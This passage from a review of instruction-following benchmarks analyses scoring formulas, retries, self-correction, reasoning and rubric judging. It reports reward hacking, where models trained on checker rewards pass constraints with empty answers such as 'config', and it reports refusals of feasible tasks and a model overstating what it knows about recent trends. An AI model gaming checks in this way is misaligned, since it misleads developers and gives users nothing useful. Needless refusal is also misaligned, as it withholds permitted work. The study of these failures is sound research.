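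If every prompt has the same number of constraints, the difference between the two scores comes entirely from partial successes:

constraint-level − prompt-level = (share of answers that fail) × (average share of constraints that failed answers meet)

If 22.4% of answers met all their constraints and the rest met half, constraint-level accuracy would be 22.4 + 77.6 × 0.5 = 61.2%. It can equal the pass rate only if failed answers meet no constraints. Equal scores therefore suggest a fault that ruins whole answers, such as a cut-off or a refusal.

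But DeepSeek's two figures combine prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, and the formula does not hold for such a mixture. Suppose a test has 100 prompts with one constraint and 100 with ten. A model passes 80 of the one-constraint prompts. It passes none of the ten-constraint prompts but meets 36% of their constraints. Its prompt-level accuracy is 80/200 = 40%, and its constraint-level accuracy is (80 + 360)/1,100 = 40%. The scores are equal even though the model may have met some of the constraints in every ten-constraint prompt.

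DeepSeek's failed answers must have met some constraints too. Its constraint-level accuracy fell from 80.8% with one constraint to 11.6% with 12, and prompts with more constraints count for more in the overall figure. Weighting every prompt equally would therefore put the figure above 22.4%, and the excess over prompt-level accuracy would be partial credit. To find all-or-nothing failure, a tester has to compare the two scores on prompts with the same number of constraints, *k*.

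Vasileva attributes the equal scores to the missing tags. They probably contributed, but DeepSeek omitted the tags in about 27% of its responses and failed 78% of the prompts, so most of its failures need another explanation.

The output limit described earlier explains part of the failure. When Vasileva raised the limit and gave the model no other help, the model kept 87.7% of its constraint-level accuracy with each added constraint, up from 73.0%. At those rates, it would keep 59% of its starting accuracy after four added constraints, rather than 28%. Its threshold, the *k* at which prompt-level accuracy first drops below 50%, rose from three to five. The limit therefore caused much of what looked like an inability to combine constraints, though accuracy still fell by about 12% with each added constraint even with the higher limit.

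### Reading the failed answers

Two models can fail the same constraint for different reasons. Vasileva sorted the answers that used a banned letter. In some, the letter appeared in the text the model was asked to write. In others, it appeared when the model declared the task impossible and explained why, or when it restated the rule, as in "no letter 'k'".

| Model | Failures | Letter in the requested text | Refusal | Rule restated |
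|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 34 | 397 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 8 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 146 | 72 | 28 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 511 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B failed a similar number of times, but Llama always attempted the text, while GPT-5.4 Pro usually did not. Training GPT-5.4 Pro to avoid letters more reliably would not raise its score much unless it also refused less often.

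The position of a mistake can also help explain it, since a model that gradually forgets a rule should break it mostly towards the end. Among the answers that used the banned letter in the requested text, 71% did so within the first fifth of the response. Vasileva concludes that models use the letter almost immediately or not at all. But a model that ignored the ban would also use a common letter within the first few words, so an early mistake does not show that the model was trying to avoid the letter.

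### Accumulated misses or load

Once the faults are removed, constraint-level accuracy helps separate two causes of failure on the hard tier. A similar rate across tiers suggests *accumulated misses*, where the model fails more prompts because each has more constraints to miss. A lower rate on the hard tier suggests *load*, where the other constraints make each one harder to meet.

Suppose a model meets 90% of constraints in a tier with one constraint per prompt and 75% in a tier with five, and failures are independent. It then passes 90% of the one-constraint prompts and 24% of the five-constraint prompts. If it still met 90% of constraints in the harder tier, it would pass 59% of the prompts there. So 31 points of the drop come from accumulation, because each prompt has more constraints to fail, and the other 35 come from load, because the model meets each constraint less often when a prompt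 has more of them.

The same model can show both patterns. In Vasileva's test, Claude 4.7 Opus met between 78% and 85% of constraints at every stack size from one to six, but its prompt-level accuracy fell below 50% at six, mostly because of accumulation. With ten constraints, its constraint-level accuracy fell to 44%, which looks like load. Cut-off answers could also contribute, since a smaller budget had already lowered this model's ranking by eight places.

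A flat rate is only good evidence if the tiers contain the same mix of constraints. ComplexIF's rate is flat, but its solvability filter removed combinations that interfere badly. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a flat or rising rate on MathIF, their benchmark of 420 mathematics problems with one to three constraints each. They suggest that additional constraints may help models follow each one. But they built the problems with two or three constraints from 30 chosen pairs and 15 chosen triples, which may contain more of the easy constraints. Comparing the rate for each type of constraint across tiers avoids this problem.

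### Retries, correction and planning

Scores alone are not enough to explain why a model fails, so researchers use interventions to test possible explanations. If a model fails because it is inconsistent, giving it more tries should help. If it overlooks mistakes it could fix, asking it to review its answer should help, and if it starts writing without organising the constraints, asking it to plan first should help. Vasileva tried all three interventions on three models.

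For the retries, each model wrote five answers to every prompt, and the prompt counted as passed if any answer met the whole stack. If the tries are independent, a model that passes each with probability *p* should pass at least once in five with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, as with ComplexIF's eight-try filter. The gain is largest when *p* is about one third, where five tries should add 53 points. The measured gains were less than half of that:

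| Model | Largest measured gain (points) | Largest gain predicted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 | 53 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 22 | 54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 | 51 |

The five answers almost always differed in wording, so the models were not just repeating themselves. The explanation is probably that some prompts are harder than others. If a model had a 60% chance of passing on 55% of prompts and no chance on the rest, it would pass 33% with one try and 54% with five, a gain of 21 points. Some failures are therefore due to chance, but the model fails many prompts however often it tries. Claude 4.6 Opus's threshold rose from three constraints to five.

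To test self-correction, Vasileva gave each model its own answer and asked it to check and revise it. Prompt-level accuracy rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus. GPT-5.5's threshold rose from seven to eight. Vasileva thinks a second pass helps most when models follow single constraints least reliably, because it fixes answers that nearly passed. DeepSeek may also have gained because a second pass gave it another chance to finish its answer and include the tags.

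Planning made no clear difference. Vasileva told the models to write a plan before the answer, and compared the results with runs that had a matching number of tokens but no such instruction. Fitted to all three models, constraint-level accuracy was:

without a plan: 93.0% × 0.948^(*k* − 1)

with a plan: 90.2% × 0.952^(*k* − 1)

At *k* = 8, both formulas give 64%. GPT-5.5's threshold fell from eight to seven, but this is weak evidence because its threshold without a plan also differed by one between the main test (seven) and this one (eight). Two of the models always wrote the plan and the third wrote it 56% of the time, so ignoring the instruction cannot explain the result for all three.

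### Rewriting the prompt

The model may also be able to follow the constraints if they are presented better. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each stack once, without adding or removing constraints, and reused the new version for every request with that stack. The rewrite groups constraints by type, merges those that overlap, includes rules for which to prioritise when two conflict, and ends with a reminder to verify every item.

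Over stacks of 8 to 20 constraints, the follow rate rose by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini, the weakest model, and by 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It fell by 1.2 points for Sonnet, the strongest, which is within the margin of error. Anand and Chattaraj also tried two controls, one that only made the prompt longer and one that only sorted the constraints by type. These are the follow rates with 20 constraints:

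| Prompt | GPT-5-mini (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 45.3 | 62.7 |
| Rewritten | 32.2 | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Only longer | 21.2 | 48.2 | 48.6 |
| Only reordered | 21.4 | 46.3 | 50.1 |

Neither control produces much of the gain for GPT-5-mini, so the gain must come from the rewriting itself. The evidence for this is weaker for Gemini, because extra length alone produced more than half of its gain at this size.

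Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model already organises the constraints as it reads, so the rewrite adds nothing. Sonnet's results do not fit this very well, because sorting the constraints lowered its follow rate by almost 13 points. That should not happen if Sonnet already organises them itself.

The rewriting may also help models handle contradictory constraints, which has little to do with organisation. The experiment used the unscreened stacks described earlier, and every stack of 20 contains a contradiction. A note about priorities could stop a weak model from abandoning several constraints to satisfy one. Repeating the experiment on satisfiable stacks would show how much of the gain remains.

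Anand and Chattaraj found a similar pattern in nine models from three companies. Gains from rewriting tended to be smaller for models that did better on the original prompts, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the gain is the new score minus the original one. If a model scores low on the original prompts by chance, it looks weaker and its gain looks larger.

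### Turning reasoning on

Reasoning produced larger gains than a planning prompt. Xu and colleagues compared reasoning settings on ComplexIF's program-checked tasks:

| Model | Reasoning | Tasks passed (%) | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Off | 16.0 | About 700 |
| | On | 28.0 | 5,300–6,100 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Off | 22.3 | About 700 |
| | On | 37.6 | 5,300–6,100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Low | 12.7 | 767 |
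| | Medium | 16.5 | 1,217 |
| | High | 23.1 | 4,088 |

With reasoning on, the 9B model passed more tasks than the 27B model did without it. But reasoning used 30,000 to 35,000 extra tokens for each additional task Qwen3.5 27B passed. Returns diminished quickly for GPT-OSS 120B, which used about 12,000 extra tokens per additional pass when going from low to medium effort and about 43,500 from medium to high.

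A model could also use the extra tokens for retries. One Qwen answer with reasoning uses about as many tokens as eight without it. If a checker can run while the model is in use, picking the best of those eight might work equally well, so a fair test of reasoning would compare the two methods using the same number of tokens.

#### Why a plan may not be enough

Xu and colleagues think that reasoning lets a model plan its answer around the constraints and check it. Vasileva's results suggest that the checking matters more than the planning. A model can plan to write 50 words, but it cannot count words it has not written yet. During reasoning, it can draft the text, count the words, and revise before answering.

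A model can understand a constraint, know how to check it, and still fail to meet it. One of Vasileva's prompts asks for seven sentences whose word counts read the same in both directions. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted the sentences, noticed that one had 11 words and needed 10, and fixed it. But its final answer had sentences of 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs that should have matched were off by one.

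The two experiments also had different baselines. Xu and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. Vasileva says Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro already reason at length, so asking them for a plan may have added little. Testing one model with reasoning off, with only a planning prompt, and with reasoning on would separate these explanations.

### Why studies from 2025 found that reasoning hurts

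Two papers from May 2025 seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step before answering and measured how many constraints they met. All but one model did worse on IFEval. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%.

Two strong models lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6% to 90.2% with either the step-by-step prompt or its built-in reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 lost 0.9 points with the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart with built-in reasoning, scored 1.9 points below V3, but the two also differ in their training.

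Li and colleagues read the answers to see what had changed. Reasoning helped with layout and exact wording, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful comment that broke one, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

They also measured *constraint attention*, the average weight a model gives to the words stating the constraints while it writes its answer. It was usually lower after reasoning, and in Qwen2.5 1.5B it fell further on the prompts where reasoning hurt. This fits the idea that the model fails because it attends less to the constraints, but the lower attention could also be a side effect of whatever caused the failure.

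Asking the models to review their reasoning and answer gave mixed results. On IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 57.7% with step-by-step reasoning alone to 74.3% with the review, compared with 63.6% without reasoning. Llama 3.2 1B fell from 40.7% to 34.9%. Reviewing an answer helps only if the model can recognise its mistakes, which may be why DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much stronger model, gained from self-correction in 2026.

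Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF, and even the best, Qwen3-14B, passed 50.7% of prompts. The three models they examined more closely followed constraints less often when their reasoning was longer. Harder problems could cause both longer reasoning and more missed constraints, but Fu and colleagues also forced a 1.5-billion-parameter model to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints the model met.

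The most useful diagnostic test was to repeat the constraints at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. This raised Qwen3-32B's prompt-level accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3%, so on many of the prompts it had failed, the model could meet the constraints but had lost track of them by the time it answered. The reminder also lowered the share of problems it solved correctly from 70.0% to 63.8%.

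These results are compatible with the gains on ComplexIF because models used their reasoning for different things. On MathIF, models reason mostly about the mathematics, and the constraints on the answer are secondary. ComplexIF's tasks need little problem-solving, so models can reason about the constraints instead. Many of these constraints require counting and exact wording, both of which Li and colleagues found to improve with reasoning. IFEval's constraints are simpler, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already met more than 90% of them, so there was little room for improvement.

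The models also changed. Many in the 2025 studies had not been trained to reason before answering, or had learned to do so mainly from mathematics. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematical reasoning written by another model, its accuracy on MathIF fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. The Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS models in the ComplexIF experiment have built-in reasoning, and all three did better when they reasoned more.

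## Whether a high score on the hard tier means the request was followed

A checker tests only the form of an answer, so a model can pass a hard prompt without doing what the user asked. In one IFBench prompt, the user asks what a Python function does and forbids repeating any word more than five times. A model trained to pass format checks replied with the single word "config" and passed. Before that training, the same model had explained the function in three sentences and also passed.

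### Higher scores and poorer answers

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues scored leading models on IFBench in two ways. The first score was the usual prompt-level accuracy under loose scoring. For the second, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the request, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower ratings.

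All the models that the researchers tested without the constraints got high ratings, so these models generally write good answers. Adding the constraints lowered every model's rating, and the models with the best constraint scores lost the most.

DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The rating fell to 2.00, but the answer passed because the checker only counts numbers. A full explanation containing exactly five numbers would also have passed.

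Yoon and colleagues point out that Artificial Analysis measures instruction following in its published ranking with IFBench's constraint scores alone, so an answer like DeepSeek's would not count against a model.

### Training on the checkers' verdicts

*Reward hacking* means that a model raises the score it is trained on without doing what its developers wanted. To see whether checkers encourage it, Yoon and colleagues trained five small models with checker verdicts as the only reward, as Pyatkin and colleagues had done. The five were Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with reasoning on and off, and Tülu 3 8B. They then trained the same models with a corrected reward called CALIF. These are the averages on IFBench, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the only judge of quality:

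| Training | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checker reward | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Corrected reward | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Training with the checker reward lowered quality in all five models. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts that a model had failed before training and passed afterwards, and by 1.26 points on prompts that it had passed both times.

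Constraints on words were the hardest for the models before training. Training raised constraint satisfaction most on these, but it also lowered quality most and made the answers much shorter. Progress on a hard tier may therefore be more misleading than progress on an easy one, because short, empty answers help most with hard constraints.

Released models show a similar pattern. OLMo 3, an open model family, has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs, and in each one the later version satisfied more constraints but gave poorer answers. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the checkers may not be the only cause.

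### How the corrected reward works

CALIF relies on the idea that a real answer to a request should be fairly likely given the request alone. "Config" is a very unlikely reply to someone who wants an explanation of some code. For an answer with *T* tokens, the measure is the average log-likelihood:

ℓ = (1/*T*) × Σₜ log P(token *t* given the request and the earlier tokens)

The value is negative, and closer to zero for more predictable text. A frozen copy of the model from before training calculates it, without seeing the constraints. The reward then takes four steps:

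1. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. The frozen copy scores both answers, which gives a lower limit ℓ₀ and an upper limit ℓ₁.
2. During training, the model writes a new answer, and the checkers return *r*, the share of constraints it meets.
3. The frozen copy calculates ℓ for the new answer.
4. The reward depends on where ℓ falls:

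| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | *r* |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | *r* + 0.1, if the answer meets at least one constraint |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

Suppose the likelihood limits for a request are −1.8 and −0.9, and three answers each meet every constraint. A one-word reply with a likelihood of −5 earns 1.0, a proper explanation at −1.3 earns 1.1, and a text that keeps repeating one phrase, at −0.4, earns zero. Prompts in the training data have at most five constraints, so each constraint is worth at least 0.2 and the model cannot gain by giving one up for the 0.1 bonus. If the two limits are in the wrong order, no answer gets the bonus, and any answer above ℓ₁ still earns zero.

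CALIF has an upper limit because models can also exploit a reward for likelihood. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded more likely answers, Qwen3 1.7B began to repeat itself. Its average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. With CALIF, the rating was 4.01 with both limits, 3.51 with only the lower limit, and 2.16 with only the upper limit.

A more common safeguard is to penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. With a penalty strong enough to keep Qwen3 1.7B's quality at 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 28.8% for CALIF.

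CALIF still loses more than half of the gain from the checker reward. Some of that gain came from answers like "config", so losing that part does no harm. But likelihood only approximates quality, and rewarding it may also discourage good answers to awkward constraints. For example, a model that isn't given the rule will assign a low probability to a text made only of words of prime length.

### Constraints that leave little room

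A few IFBench constraint types make a good answer impossible, which is one possible objection to these findings. Xu and colleagues removed one from ComplexIF because its checker accepts only a fixed list of 27 capitals in a fixed order, and another because its checker accepts only an exact copy of part of an earlier request. The judges also penalise short answers to some extent because their instructions ask about depth and creativity, so an answer limited to a few words will lose marks however well the model writes it.

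But a lack of room for a better answer cannot explain the results on prompts that a model passed both before and after training, because its earlier answer met the same constraint and was better.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested the reply more directly. They gave 21 models mathematics problems, questions that require combining several facts, and programming tasks, and kept only the tasks that each model solved. From each correct answer they derived five constraints that the answer already met, such as its length or a word it contained. They then added these constraints to the prompt and ran the model again. Since the model's first answer was correct and met all five constraints, a correct solution was always possible.

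Models still failed some of the tasks they had just solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, solving 91.4% of them again. GPT-4.1 mini solved 76.3%, although it meets 90.9% of the constraints in IFEval. In a separate mathematics test that required 1 to 16 keywords, eight models included more than 94% of the keywords on average but solved only 84% of the problems again.

The constraints cause only part of this loss. Because Qi and colleagues start from tasks that the model solved, any change to the prompt can only lower the score. As a control, they reworded mathematics problems to be as long as the versions with constraints. Six models solved an average of 94.6% of the reworded problems, compared with 89.4% of those with constraints. Qi and colleagues call the loss from rewording negligible, but it is about half the size of the loss with constraints. A few constraints may also have been wrong,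 since 5 of the 200 they checked by hand did not match the original answer. With five constraints per prompt, an error rate of 2.5% would affect about 12% of prompts.

The remaining loss suggests that constraints compete with the task for the model's attention. Qi and colleagues examined seven models on mathematics and found that the models attended more to the constraints when they got a problem wrong than when they got it right, especially near the end of the answer. Li and colleagues had linked missed constraints to low attention on those constraints. Both results fit a trade-off between following the constraints and solving the task, although neither proves that attention causes the failures.

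### Predicting other kinds of instruction following

Many instructions concern things that no short program can check, such as tone, audience or honesty. ComplexIF has a second set of 1,471 tasks for these, scored with *rubric items*, or yes-or-no criteria. Xu and colleagues based this set on AdvancedIF, a benchmark whose prompts and criteria people wrote by hand. Simple programs check about a fifth of the items, and model judges score the rest.

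In one of these tasks, the model plays a social media adviser whose knowledge of trends ends in early 2023 and who must say so if asked about later trends. The user asks which hashtags are popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, confidently described the latest trends instead of admitting this limit. It met the other five criteria, including a playful tone and at least one emoji, but failed the one that mattered most to a user relying on the advice.

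The 14 models met 90.6% of rubric items on average, far more than the 37.5% of constraints they met on the program-checked tasks. But a rubric task has 6.8 items on average, and the models passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of whole tasks. The models rank similarly on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so program-checked scores seem to predict the rest of instruction following very well.

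The agreement is much weaker among the best models. The same seven lead both rankings:

| Model | Rank on program-checked tasks | Rank on rubric tasks | Rubric tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | 4 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 1 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 4 | 7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5 | 6 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 71.5 |
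| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 5 | 69.7 |

Within this group, the correlation is only 0.43. Seven models are too few for a precise figure, but much of the 0.92 correlation clearly comes from the difference between strong and weak models. Someone choosing between two leading models would learn little about how they compare on one set of tasks from their scores on the other.

The rubric scores also have weaknesses, because they depend on the choice of judge and the judges disagree about some items. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 93% to 95% of the items they both judged, but they would agree on about 85% by chance, since about 90% of items pass. After correcting for chance, agreement was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

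Claude Opus 4.6's first place is also less secure than it looks. Opus wrote the rubric tasks, Xu and colleagues kept only those it could solve, and it was one of the three judges. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is 6.0 points when Opus is the judge and 1.6 points when GPT-5.5 is.

#### Evidence from real requests

In *WILDIFEVAL*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 7,523 requests that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. A language model split each request into constraints, 3.25 on average, and another judged the answers. The best models, which date from 2024, met every constraint in about 70% of requests.

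WildIFEval and IFEval rank models similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90, a measure of how often two rankings agree on which of two models is better. But WildIFEval's correlation with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, is 0.96, and a high MMLU score doesn't prove that a model follows instructions. These figures mostly show that models good at one thing tend to be good at others, so a high correlation between two instruction-following tests is weak evidence that they measure the same skill.

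#### What happens when scores rise

Training one model to do better on a test is a stricter check than comparing many models, because it shows whether a higher score brings other improvements with it. Yoon and colleagues ran their trained models on AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts and on ComplexBench, another benchmark with judged criteria. These are averages over the same five models, in percent:

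| Measure | Before training | Checker reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, all constraints met | 27.0 | 44.9 | 34.6 |
| AdvancedIF, all criteria met | 28.3 | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| ComplexBench, format and length | 53.4 | 56.0 | 54.4 |
| ComplexBench, usefulness and accuracy | 57.7 | 51.4 | 57.6 |

The checker reward raised IFBench scores by 18 points but barely changed AdvancedIF scores. It slightly improved adherence to format and length instructions, which are closest to what the checkers test, but made answers less useful. The corrected reward raised IFBench scores less but AdvancedIF scores more. A higher IFBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model follows other instructions better if the developer trained it on checkers alone, and outsiders often cannot tell whether that happened.

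AdvancedIF may not stay a demanding comparison for long. Mercor's undated *AdvancedIF* leaderboard lists a top score of 86.7% on 1,645 tasks. Surge AI, a data company that helped Meta build the benchmark, writes that leading models have largely mastered its simple, independent constraints.

### What developers and users ask for

A hard tier is also less useful if nobody would make the requests in it. Vasileva's prompts ban the letter "e", MERA's require exactly 492 characters, and some of IFBench's allow only words whose length is a prime number. Surge AI dismisses even the much milder IFEval as a test of "letter-counting and formatting tricks". In *Complex-IF and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that programs can check only narrow, surface-level constraints, while real instructions depend on context.

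Developers write many constraints that a program can check. Mao and Chen studied 1,232 prompt templates from applications on GitHub, all with at least one requirement for the output. These requirements made up 46.4% of a template's text on average. The table shows which formats the templates specified. Some specified more than one, so the shares total slightly more than 100%.

| Format | Share of templates (%) |
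|---|---|
| Free-form text | 50.8 |
| Labelled sections | 15.0 |
| JSON | 14.0 |
| List | 12.7 |
| Markdown | 8.9 |

Mao and Chen also cite a 2024 study of developers' prompts in which more than 80% of the output constraints were objectively verifiable. These were mostly required fields, formats, lengths, and words to include or avoid. Checkers therefore suit this kind of work well, but the hardest benchmarks often test other kinds of constraints. MERA's IFHardBench, for example, seldom requires JSON or a table.

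In WildIFEval, a dataset of requests from people chatting with models, the most common constraints say what an answer should include, avoid or emphasise. One user wanted a 16-line poem about a nervous puppy that mentions its black spots and has at least two lines of dialogue from its new family. A program could count the lines, but it would have trouble identifying who is speaking. To build the dataset, Lior and colleagues left out programming requests and kept only the 10% of requests most likely to contain constraints, so it shows which constraints people choose but not how often they use any.

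Requests at work can be harder still because the constraints depend on each other. Surge AI's benchmark, ComplexConstraints, has 75 prompts written by professionals, and the best models score below 40% on it. One prompt asks for a weekly restaurant schedule that covers every shift, allows for days off and exempts some staff from preparing pork for religious reasons. Surge AI sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in showing that simpler tests fall short. A program could check much of the restaurant schedule if the prompt asked for a fixed format, so realistic constraints do not always need a model judge.

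The main defence of artificial constraints is that they isolate one skill. Lior and colleagues accept that tests built from chosen constraints allow a more controlled analysis, while real requests are noisy. A tester can change a character limit from 492 to 500 without changing anything else, which is impossible with a request for a more professional tone. Responses also rarely meet artificial constraints unless the prompt asks for them. Many of the rubric items that models meet 90.6% of the time describe what a good assistant would do anyway, so meeting them is weaker evidence that the instruction affected the response.

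The skill they isolate can also matter in real use. Length was the hardest type of constraint for models in WildIFEval, and many of the worst failures involved an exact number of words, such as a script of 300 words. A model judge may miscount those words, but the result agrees with what checkers find. Models' difficulty with exact counts therefore affects real requests, even if few people need exactly 492 characters.

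This defence addresses what artificial constraints measure, but not answers like "config", which show no control over wording. A tester can catch most of these by having a judge rate the answers that pass the checkers. Answers that fail already score zero, so a hard tier leaves relatively few to rate.
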